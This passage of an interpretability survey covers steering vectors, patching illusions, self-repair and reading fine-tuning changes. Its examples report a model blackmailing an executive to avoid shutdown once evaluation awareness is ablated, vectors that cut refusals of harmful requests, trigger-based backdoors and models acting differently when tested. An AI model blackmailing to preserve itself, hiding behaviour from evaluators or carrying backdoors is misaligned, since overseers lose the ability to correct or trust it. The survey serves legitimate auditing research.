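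#### One effect from hundreds of directions

Different directions can produce the same large effect. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) began with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. It then searched for vectors that were perpendicular to the first vector and to one another but produced the same activations eight layers later. More than 800 of them also made the model write code.

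The new vectors had to be much longer than the original. At the original's length, the ones tested had no effect and the model refused as usual. If each vector points only slightly towards something that later layers respond to, that would explain the extra length, but not why the average of the first 20 produced a refusal instead of code. If the layers in between were linear, the average of several vectors with the same effect would also have that effect.

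The author suggests that the model may represent common concepts in several redundant ways, or that the long vectors may push activations into states that never occur naturally. The next section discusses controls for the second possibility.

### Cost, detail and prompts

| Method | Main cost | What it describes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Targeted Steering | Text for 50,000 vectors at each layer | Changes in 16,384 SAE features | Short, open-ended openings |
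| *Disentangling Steering Vectors* | Text and judge calls for each direction | Anything a judge can put into a phrase | Two sets of texts, then general instructions |
| MELBO | A separate optimisation for each vector | Only the size of the change, until someone reads the text | Often one |
| *Power Steering* | About 15 passes for each pair of layers | Only the size of the change, until someone reads the text | Often one |

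Measuring effects from text takes a lot of compute. Chalnev and colleagues generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for each of the SAE's 16,384 features, or about 470 million tokens. The fitted map then let them predict the effects of other vectors with little compute, though less reliably than by measuring them. Soo and colleagues steered only at layer 12 because no one had released maps for other layers.

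A judge can detect changes that an SAE can't, such as a change in how an argument develops over a paragraph. It is less suited to detecting small changes in frequency. If steering makes a word appear in 3% of responses instead of 1%, a judge given ten pairs will probably miss it, but averaging over hundreds of texts could reveal it.

Searching with one prompt takes little compute, but the resulting vector may not work on other prompts. Ayyub and Strand used a single request for a phishing email to find vectors that also reduced refusals for some categories of harmful request but not others. Adding prompts doesn't necessarily improve transfer. In one *Power Steering* experiment, vectors built from 32 prompts in two datasets transferred between those datasets about as well as vectors built from one prompt.

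## When a measured effect suggests the wrong meaning

Suppose that adding a vector v makes a model flatter its users, and that a researcher has measured this carefully over many generated answers. It is tempting to conclude that v represents flattery. The measurement can be right and the conclusion still wrong, because the conclusion depends on several further claims:

1. The flattery comes from v's direction, and other pushes of the same size would not have caused it.
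2. Adding v has this effect on most inputs, at strengths close to those that occur naturally.
3. The model ordinarily uses the pathway through which v acts.
4. Flattery is what v changes, not a by-product of some other change, such as a different opening sentence.

When ablating a component has little effect, researchers also conclude that the component doesn't matter. This inference is valid only if the rest of the model works the same way after the ablation.

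### Effects that any large push would have

A vector that impairs a model's reasoning can look as if it targets a specific behaviour. The model may no longer identify a scenario as artificial, or work out why blackmail is wrong. A researcher who recorded only those outcomes might conclude that the vector suppresses evaluation awareness or promotes blackmail.

Models can also react to a change in their activations regardless of what the vector represents. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* cites evidence that random vectors and noise can activate the features that lead a model to report that its activations have been altered. Such a report therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the concept in the vector.

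A matched-norm control, which repeats the edit with a random vector of the same length, tests whether an effect depends on the vector's direction and whether it could be noise. *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compares a vector for automated grading with such a control. In a simulated scenario that tests for murder, changing the grading vector's strength from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate from 0.54 to 0.88, while the same change with the random vector raised it only from 0.66 to 0.72. In a scenario about leaking information, the grading vector raised the rate from 0.72 to 0.88, but the random vector lowered it by the same amount, from 0.78 to 0.62. The direction seems to matter in the first scenario, but the second result could be noise.

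Random directions are an easy comparison, because later layers respond weakly to most of them. In Anthropic's J-lens experiments, the next MLP block in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A vector for an unrelated concept is a harder test. Gentic.news reports that when researchers steered the open model GLM-5, a vector about shelf placement changed blackmail rates as much as a vector about evaluations did. This shows that the effect isn't specific to evaluation awareness. Controls are meant to reveal this, though the article treats the result as a problem with the control.

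Vectors for related concepts can be even harder to tell apart by their effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with SAE features related to scheming and with others related to sycophancy. The two sets of features raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. A researcher who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that evaluation awareness is specifically connected to scheming.

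### Averages that hide opposite effects

Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as preferring immediate rewards and being willing to manipulate people. Each came from 250 pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the answer at the end. Braun then added each vector on 500 new questions and measured how much the logit gap between the two answers changed.

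Steering moved the gap in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction on about a third of the questions. For the least steerable behaviours, this reversal happened about half the time, so the vector's name did not predict its effect on a given question.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference for each pair, Δᵢ, and the steering vector v, which is the average of those differences. The other is separability:

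d′ = (distance between the two groups' averages along v) / (spread within the groups)

Higher values of either went with larger average effects and fewer reversals.

The more the pairs disagree, the shorter v is relative to the individual differences Δᵢ. These differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, where most of each difference cancelled out in the average. Because v is the average of the Δᵢ, the average component of Δᵢ along v has length |v|. Dividing this by the typical length of Δᵢ gives a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least, so even a reliable vector matches individual pairs only loosely.

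*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) looked for a similar predictor across 50 behaviours, but the size of the gap between positive and negative activations explained only 0.2% of the variation in how strongly the steered text expressed the trait. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, whose measure divides the gap by the spread within each group. A wide gap doesn't separate the groups well if the activations within them are spread even more widely. Braun also measured the logits of fixed answers rather than generated text.

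Braun compared seven types of training prompt: the original and six variants with added instructions, worked examples or both. Steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their average effects were similar. Depending on the prompt type, the vectors pushed 29–43% of answers the wrong way. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with every prompt type, but steering often worked on different questions. Since two nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar average effects while helping on different inputs, we can't tell from the average effect which vector, if either, is the model's representation of the behaviour.

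Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. The evidence fits this explanation, but it is correlational and comes from one layer of one model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models towards and away from awareness of being tested, and found that the effect on safety differed between models.

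### Opening an unused pathway

Patching is an intervention that copies part of an activation from one run into another. If h is the original activation, h′ is the activation from the other run and v has length one, patching along v replaces h with

h + ((h′ − h) · v)v

If the output changes as though the model had received the other input, it seems natural to conclude that v carries the relevant information.

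Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a vector v can change the output even when v is the sum of two unrelated directions, neither of which ordinarily carries the information to the output. For the patch to work, the activations in the two runs must differ along v, and moving along v must affect the output. The sum can meet the first condition through a disconnected direction, which differs between the runs but isn't used by any later computation. It can meet the second through a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

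Their example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Because h₂ is 0 without patching, the output equals x and comes entirely from h₃. The table shows the results of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What the patch copies | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
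| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| The whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the third row, the patch involves only h₁ and h₂, and of these only h₁ differs between the two runs. The output doesn't depend on h₁, but the patch splits the difference equally between h₁ and h₂. This moves h₂ from 0 to 2, a value it never takes on a real input, and the output weight doubles it. The resulting output is exactly what we would expect if (1, 1, 0)/√2 stored the input.

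#### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat one name and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads detect the position of the repeated name and later heads use this to copy the other name. An MLP layer between these two groups of heads appeared to contribute almost nothing.

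One study used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The study compared the learned direction with two other patches by how much each reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| Location | Learned direction | After removing the part that the relevant later weights ignore | Whole activation |
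|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after the same layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about names.

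"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also reports a similar pattern when changing facts, such as making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It shows that small weight edits can work the same way, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

#### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They consider these directions genuine facts about how a network distributes information, and they argue that the test rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the three-number network, removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

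That result depends on the shortened vector keeping its new length. If it is rescaled to length one, as Wu and colleagues report the original code did, the output is 5 and the accepted direction passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too, because only one direction in this small network affects the output and both vectors reduce to it. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the right direction here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden state would swap the directions' roles. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

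The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues interpret the MLP patch as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component that consistently supplies half of the required shift is important, because models often spread a signal over several components. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction for facts was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. This criticism is fair, but the experiments with names used new names and sentence templates.

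The score of −8% matters more for interpreting v than the name for the phenomenon. Copying the whole MLP activation transfers everything the layer would contribute on the other input, but it didn't move the answer towards the other name, so the 46.7% is a poor measure of what the layer ordinarily does.

#### Parts that outdo the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. In the three-number network they add up exactly, since the three directions in the table change the output by 4, 4 and −4, and the whole activation changes it by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. By this standard, even the effect of the well-supported residual stream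 direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

Much of the excess comes from the usual DAS training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a film review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction trained with this loss changed the answer three times as much as copying the entire final state. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of actually changing the input, which removed most of the excess across fourteen models. At most locations inside the network, directions trained with the usual loss had a larger effect than copying the whole state, including some locations where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

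An unusually large effect from an optimised vector is not extra evidence that the model uses that vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only DAS, but the same caution probably applies to MELBO, which also searches for vectors with large effects.

### Small effects and self-repair

Later layers can partly make up for an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair between whole layers, and also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and depended partly on a small set of MLP neurons that erase what earlier components wrote.

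A measured effect could suggest the wrong meaning in at least two ways. Suppose component A adds 10 to a logit. In one model, a backup component adds 10 only when A's contribution falls below 3. In another, a second component always subtracts 60% of A's contribution.

| Condition | Logit with the backup | Logit with the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 4 |
| A at half strength | 5 | 2 |
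| A removed | 10 | 0 |
| A removed, later component held at its normal value | 0 | −6 |

Removing A changes the logit by 0 in the first model and by 4 in the second. If the later component is held at its normal value, removing A changes the logit by 10 in both models, which is A's direct contribution. Running A at half strength distinguishes the two explanations, because a later component that counteracts A responds in proportion, while a backup does nothing until A is nearly gone.

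Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each statement with a near-identical one of the opposite truth value, and moved these neurons gradually from one statement's activation to the other's. They call the setting λ. It is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the other statement's activation. They then measured how much each later direction r supported the verdict, and fitted

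support from r = own + γλ

The constant "own" is support that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection. A negative γ means r is a counterweight.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the support at new settings with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The size of γ was partly predictable from the weights alone.

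In these cases, what looks like self-repair is mostly existing opposition that weakens when its target weakens. Ahmad and colleagues propose this as the general explanation, but their evidence is narrower. In the chat models, they chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they studied one kind of task. The response is also linear only between the two natural activations, and it levels off beyond λ = −1. Real backups could still exist elsewhere.

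The same framework explains why different ablations can give different results. Setting a neuron to zero needn't put it at the midpoint, so it may remove half of the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. A small effect shows that this particular ablation changes the output little, but the model may still use the component.

### Evaluation awareness in a blackmail test

Several of these problems occur together in an experiment from Anthropic's J-lens study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readouts, which suggests that it had recognised the situation as artificial.

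The researchers collected 28 tokens of this kind, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", and ablated their J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With the ablation, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

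The researchers concluded that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour, and that removing this recognition revealed a tendency that was otherwise hidden. In most of the ablated runs, however, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong whatever the situation.

The fall from 71% to 3% is weak evidence by itself that the model stopped recognising the test. J-lens vectors are directions that make the model write particular tokens, so ablating the ones for "fake" and "benchmark" should make it write such words less often even if it still recognises the test. The rise in blackmail is more important.

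Neel Nanda objects that the ablation could also lead to blackmail merely by stopping the model from writing "this is clearly a test". The model reasons in writing before it acts, so without that sentence the rest of its reasoning may go differently and sometimes end in blackmail. The ablation would then have changed the behaviour through the written reasoning, without removing an unwritten recognition of the test that was influencing the model.

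Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the 7% rate seen after ablation, the chance of no attempts in 52 independent runs would be about 2%. But the runs may not be comparable, because the model may have stayed silent mostly on versions of the test where it was unlikely to attempt blackmail anyway.

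#### Separating the two explanations

A better experiment would change the words and the internal directions separately. To change only the words, researchers could prevent the model from choosing the 28 tokens as it writes, without editing its activations. A judge would have to check that the model didn't express the same idea in other words, such as "this looks staged". If blackmail rose about as much as it did under ablation, Nanda's explanation would be sufficient.

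To change only the internal directions, researchers could give the model the same written reasoning from earlier runs with and without the ablation, then compare how likely it is to choose blackmail as its next action. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the activations. They could also ablate 28 J-lens directions that are equally active in the emails but correspond to unrelated words. This would test whether removing that many active directions makes the model behave worse in general.

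Measuring recognition without relying on words would also help. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model organism that learned to write Python type hints, optional labels in code, during evaluation but not during deployment. Adding a steering vector made it act as if it were deployed. If ablating the J-lens vectors for "fake" and "benchmark" also stopped the type hints, the ablation would probably have changed more than the model's vocabulary.

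*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar marker. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to almost zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Steering vectors affected the marker less than prompts did. But in both studies the link between recognition and the marker is artificial, so the results may not carry over to a model that developed evaluation awareness during ordinary training.

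### Controls for each failure

Researchers need many control directions to show that an effect is specific to v, because a single control may have an unusual effect by chance. If v were no different from 19 controls, it would have a 5% chance of having the largest effect of the 20 directions. Some controls should be vectors for unrelated concepts, made in the same way as v.

A fair control for an ablation removes a component about as large as the one the tested ablation removes. Matching the lengths of the two direction vectors isn't enough, because an activation's component along a random direction in a 5,000-dimensional stream is typically only about 1.4% of the activation's length, so ablating it removes almost nothing.

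Plotting the effect against the strength of the edit shows where the effect begins. Researchers should test both adding and subtracting the direction, and express the strength relative to how much activations normally differ between prompts with and without the concept. If the behaviour changes only at strengths well beyond that difference, the result applies to a state the model does not normally enter. For patches, researchers can copy the whole activation as a baseline that requires no training.

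New prompts should differ in format as well as wording from those used to build v, because a vector built from multiple-choice questions may partly represent the answer letters. The share of inputs on which the effect reverses is as important as the average effect.

Clamping tests a proposed explanation of how v works. Suppose a researcher thinks that v causes blackmail by suppressing evaluation awareness, represented by some direction m:

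1. Run the model without v and record the component of its activations along m.
2. Add v, but hold the component along m at the recorded values. If the blackmail disappears, v probably acts through m.
3. Leave v out and set the component along m to the values it takes when v is present. If the blackmail returns, changing m is enough to cause it.

Clamping can itself push the model into unnatural states, so it needs the same test on an unrelated direction. Every run also has to use the same text. Otherwise, after the first different word, the researcher would be applying values recorded on one text to another.

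## Interpreting the changes made by fine-tuning

An auditor with a fine-tuned model may not know what the training data contained, whereas researchers who build a steering vector know which prompts it came from. One way to interpret what fine-tuning changed is to find a vector that approximates the change, then interpret that vector by its direction or its effect. This works only if the fine-tuned model behaves like the original model with a vector added.

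### When a weight edit acts like a vector

Suppose a weight matrix W reads the residual stream h. Adding a vector v to h changes the matrix's output by Wv. Changing the weights by ΔW changes it by ΔWh. The two interventions therefore have the same effect on this output if

Wv = ΔWh

The right-hand side depends on the prompt, so in general v has to as well. A constant steering vector can replace the edit only if ΔWh is about the same for every prompt.

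*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to the MLPs in most current models, which have two input matrices and one output matrix. For small changes, editing the input matrices has an effect of the same form as adding a vector to the MLP's input. Editing the output matrix adds another term, ΔW_out m, where m is the MLP's internal activation. A vector added after the MLP can supply this term, but one added before it can't.

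*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* splits the extra term into fixed directions:

ΔW_out m = s₁(p₁ · m)q₁ + s₂(p₂ · m)q₂ + …

Each q is a direction that the edit writes to the residual stream, p is the pattern in m that makes it do so, and s is a strength. If the first term is much larger than the others and p₁ · m hardly varies, the edit acts like a steering vector along q₁. If p₁ · m is large only when a trigger appears, the edit is a backdoor, which can't be distinguished from the steering vector by reading q₁ alone.

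The two-number network from earlier shows how the equivalence can fail. Its last layer adds 3·ReLU(h₂ − 1) to the "yes" logit. Fine-tuning that lowers the threshold from 1 to 0 has exactly the same effect on this logit as adding (0, 1) to the stream. But no constant vector added to the stream can match fine-tuning that raises the multiplier from 3 to 4, which increases the logit by 0 when h₂ is 0, by 1 when h₂ is 2, and by 3 when h₂ is 4.

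Adila and colleagues warn that their theory may also not hold when the changes are large. They trained one constant vector per layer on six tasks. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model, but the gap reached 11.8 points on a long-context task in Qwen 3 4B. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the vectors and the fine-tuning changed the model in the same way.

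*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tries to predict, from the base model alone, when a constant vector will be enough. It argues that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, which would help explain why such a small edit can work.

### One concept, many learned directions

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a constant vector reproduces some effects of fine-tuning well. Out-of-context reasoning means using a fact that the training examples only imply. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may work out which city it is and answer other questions about it.

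The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights while keeping the original weights fixed. They recorded the vector that a single-layer LoRA added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1.

That shows the vectors lie along one line, but they could still differ in length or sign. A stronger test is to replace the LoRA with a constant vector. Vectors averaged from the LoRA's output worked, though less reliably than the LoRA. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the LoRA on every task except a backdoor task, discussed below.

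For the tasks with codenames, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, which is the average activation for the real name (such as "London") minus the activation for its codename ("City 12345"). Steering with this difference also worked in early layers. In a similar task about numerical functions, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another.

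An auditor who compared an edit with a library of known concept vectors could miss a concept the model had clearly learned. Low similarity between two edits also doesn't show that the model learned different things from them.

One possible reason is that most of each vector has no effect on later layers. Suppose every training run produces a vector with the same useful component, of length 1, and its own useless component, of length 3, and that all these components are perpendicular. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although they have the same effect. Alternatively, the vectors may work through different pathways. Comparing the outputs of later layers in response to each vector would help distinguish these explanations.

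Vocabulary projection gave readable results only when the researchers trained the model to prefer safe options. The top tokens for that vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, as well as the unrelated "clarinet". The top tokens for the city and function vectors were unreadable. Caution has many associated words, and the model could use that vector shortly before answering. The function vectors worked in early layers, where the model still had to compute the answer.

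#### A constant vector with a conditional effect

The backdoor task trained the model to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. A constant vector, added at the last token of every prompt, learned this almost perfectly on new prompts of the same type. (Neither the vector nor the LoRA made the model good at reporting that it had a backdoor.)

Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that attention heads copy information about risk from the trigger when it is present and have nothing to copy when it is absent. In a preliminary test, restoring the original attention queries at the last token in all layers removed the backdoor's effect.

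If this explanation is right, the vector needn't resemble either risk or the trigger, and changes in attention can't always be ignored, even though they mattered little in the refusal study described earlier.

### How vectors trained by reinforcement learning work

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. It rewarded correct answers and trained one vector at a time, at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the model's weights fixed. Vectors at many layers gave similar improvements.

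A vector added at an early layer might work by turning into the vector that training would have found at a later layer. To test this, the researchers added each vector and measured how it shifted the activations at every later layer.

In Qwen, the shift after one layer was almost the same for every token, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. The similarity then fell, but stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the output. However, the shifts were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at the later layers.

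The researchers conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because Wang and colleagues found that two vectors trained at the same layer can also have low similarity. But when the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that were perpendicular to the originals, neither worked as well, so the original directions mattered at those layers.

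The vectors looked much more alike when compared by their effects at the end of the model. The average final shifts from all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, while the last layer's shift had a similarity of about 0.21 with the others.

#### The last two layers

No layers follow the last-layer vector, so projecting it onto the vocabulary should describe its effect well. In Qwen, the top token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt without the vector improved accuracy by 10–11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step".

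Most of the vector's benefit comes from how the answer begins. Its name could easily lead a researcher who knew only that it improved mathematical reasoning to think it represented reasoning.

The penultimate-layer vector in Qwen improved accuracy more, and it has only one block left to pass through. The researchers traced its routes by adding it at different points:

- **After the whole block.** Only the direct path remains, and the gain was similar to that of the last-layer vector.
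- **Between attention and the MLP.** The vector kept more than half of its full gain.
- **In the values of one attention head.** This closed the remaining gap. Adding the vector to any single head's queries or keys had little effect.

The vector therefore works partly through the direct path and partly through the MLP, and it barely changes what the model attends to. Like the heads in the refusal study, the one important head in effect adds another constant vector before the MLP. A vector trained there matched the original vector's accuracy.

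Through these routes, the vector replaced "solution" with "calculations" and promoted "To" and the line breaks and code comments that often come before a calculation. Llama's results were similar overall, but no single attention head explained the remaining gain.

### Easier to read but worse at steering

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao et al., 2026) trained constant vectors to make models imitate versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning. One vector per layer, usually in layers 5 to 20, recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. The vectors did much worse at imitating models trained in other ways. When the two models differed greatly, full fine-tuning worked best, followed by LoRA and then constant vectors. Large changes apparently need corrections that depend on the input.

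The researchers also trained vectors at individual layers and projected them onto the vocabulary. Up to about layer 20, the lists of top tokens contained word fragments and symbols, and the scores were spread out much as they are for random directions. From about layer 26, the top tokens increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". These later vectors were easier to interpret, but they steered the model less effectively than the earlier ones.

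"Wait" is useful when the model has made a mistake, but a constant vector promotes it at every token. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through more layers, which can make its effect depend on the context. To test this explanation, Cai and colleagues kept one direction at each late layer but let its strength vary from token to token. This improved performance at all four late layers they tested, but a constant version with the same number of parameters didn't.

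They also trained more sets of vectors, requiring each set to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% on science questions with the first set and still scored 62.0% with the eighth.

Still, vectors for the same task pointed in more similar directions than vectors for different tasks, even when the models they imitated had been trained with different methods. In a small sample of six pairs of science topics, greater similarity also went with better transfer from one topic to the other. Similarity between learned edits may therefore be informative when it is high, but much less so when it is low.

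These vectors could be hard for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to describe. Only 1–2% of their squared length lay in the tenth of dimensions where activations vary most, compared with 10% for a random direction. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so they are less likely to represent directions along which activations barely change.

### Reading what a model was fine-tuned on

The strongest evidence for reading edits directly comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the training topic. At each of the first five token positions, they computed

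δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

at the middle layer. They call their set of methods for interpreting δ the Activation Difference Lens.

The first method is vocabulary projection. The second, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and records which token the model predicts. Because Patchscope runs the later layers, it is closer to an effect-based reading than projection is, and it gave better results. The third method adds δ to the fine-tuned model while it generates text, which exaggerates what the model learned from fine-tuning.

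The experiments covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or express a preference for cats. At the best token position, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Steering this model made it recommend high-risk investments when it was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

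The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the general topic, while higher grades required details.

| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
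| Activation Difference Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The direction δ also affected the fine-tuned models' predictions. When Minder and colleagues replaced the component along δ with its value from before fine-tuning, the models became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text, as if fine-tuning had led them to predict the training topic everywhere. As a control, replacing components along differences between randomly chosen activations affected predictions of the training data much less.

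Direct reading worked here but not for the city and function vectors, probably because the training topic was the same in every example and had ordinary words associated with it. The model therefore learned to represent the topic even on unrelated text.

### Are these traces artefacts?

Realistic training usually covers many subjects, so it may not leave such a clear trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found come from overfitting. When they added one unrelated text for every ten training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2, though part of the drop may be because some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left few or no detectable traces.

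Other researchers now treat readable traces as a flaw in model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures the share of Patchscope tokens that reveal the training objective and regards a high share as unrealistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how easy a model organism is to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained. A method's success on a model organism is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a commercial chat model.

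Comparing the models' outputs can reveal fainter traces of fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text and finds the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. This can detect a small but consistent increase in the logit of a token the model would almost never write. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mixture of training text and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text.

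They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 hidden biases. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes. Some matches, such as "math", are so general that they could be coincidences. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

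### Reading the weights through later layers

Comparisons on ordinary text miss behaviours that leave no trace on such text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* starts from the weights instead. It takes the strongest directions q that an edit writes to the residual stream and compares three ways of turning them into tokens: vocabulary projection, the J-lens and a newer version of the J-lens called the J++-lens.

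The J++-lens averages Jacobians separately within eight groups of similar activations, then combines the averages using weights that make known intermediate concepts easier to read. It also calculates the Jacobians in a way that reduces noise. Like the J-lens, it is a single fixed matrix for each layer.

The researchers tested 12 settings based on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, and measured how highly each method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour. The J++-lens ranked it higher than vocabulary projection did in all 12 settings, and in the top ten in 11 of them. The J-lens usually improved the ranking within individual layers but rarely improved the combined ranking, because it also promoted the same unrelated words in many layers. Neither lens consistently improved readings of activation differences.

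This is good evidence that including the later layers can make a weight edit easier to read, although it comes from one small model. The researchers also chose the target words in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognise them in the lists. For the LoRA version of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words appeared even in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so those words came from the fine-tuning in general and not from the backdoor.

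### Which edits can be read directly?

Direct readings are most reliable when an edit adds roughly the same vector to every input, and that vector either acts close to the output or represents a subject with its own vocabulary. Fine-tuning on a single topic often meets these conditions, as do some last-layer vectors. Edits that act through many later layers, depend on a trigger, or combine many kinds of training are much harder to read directly.

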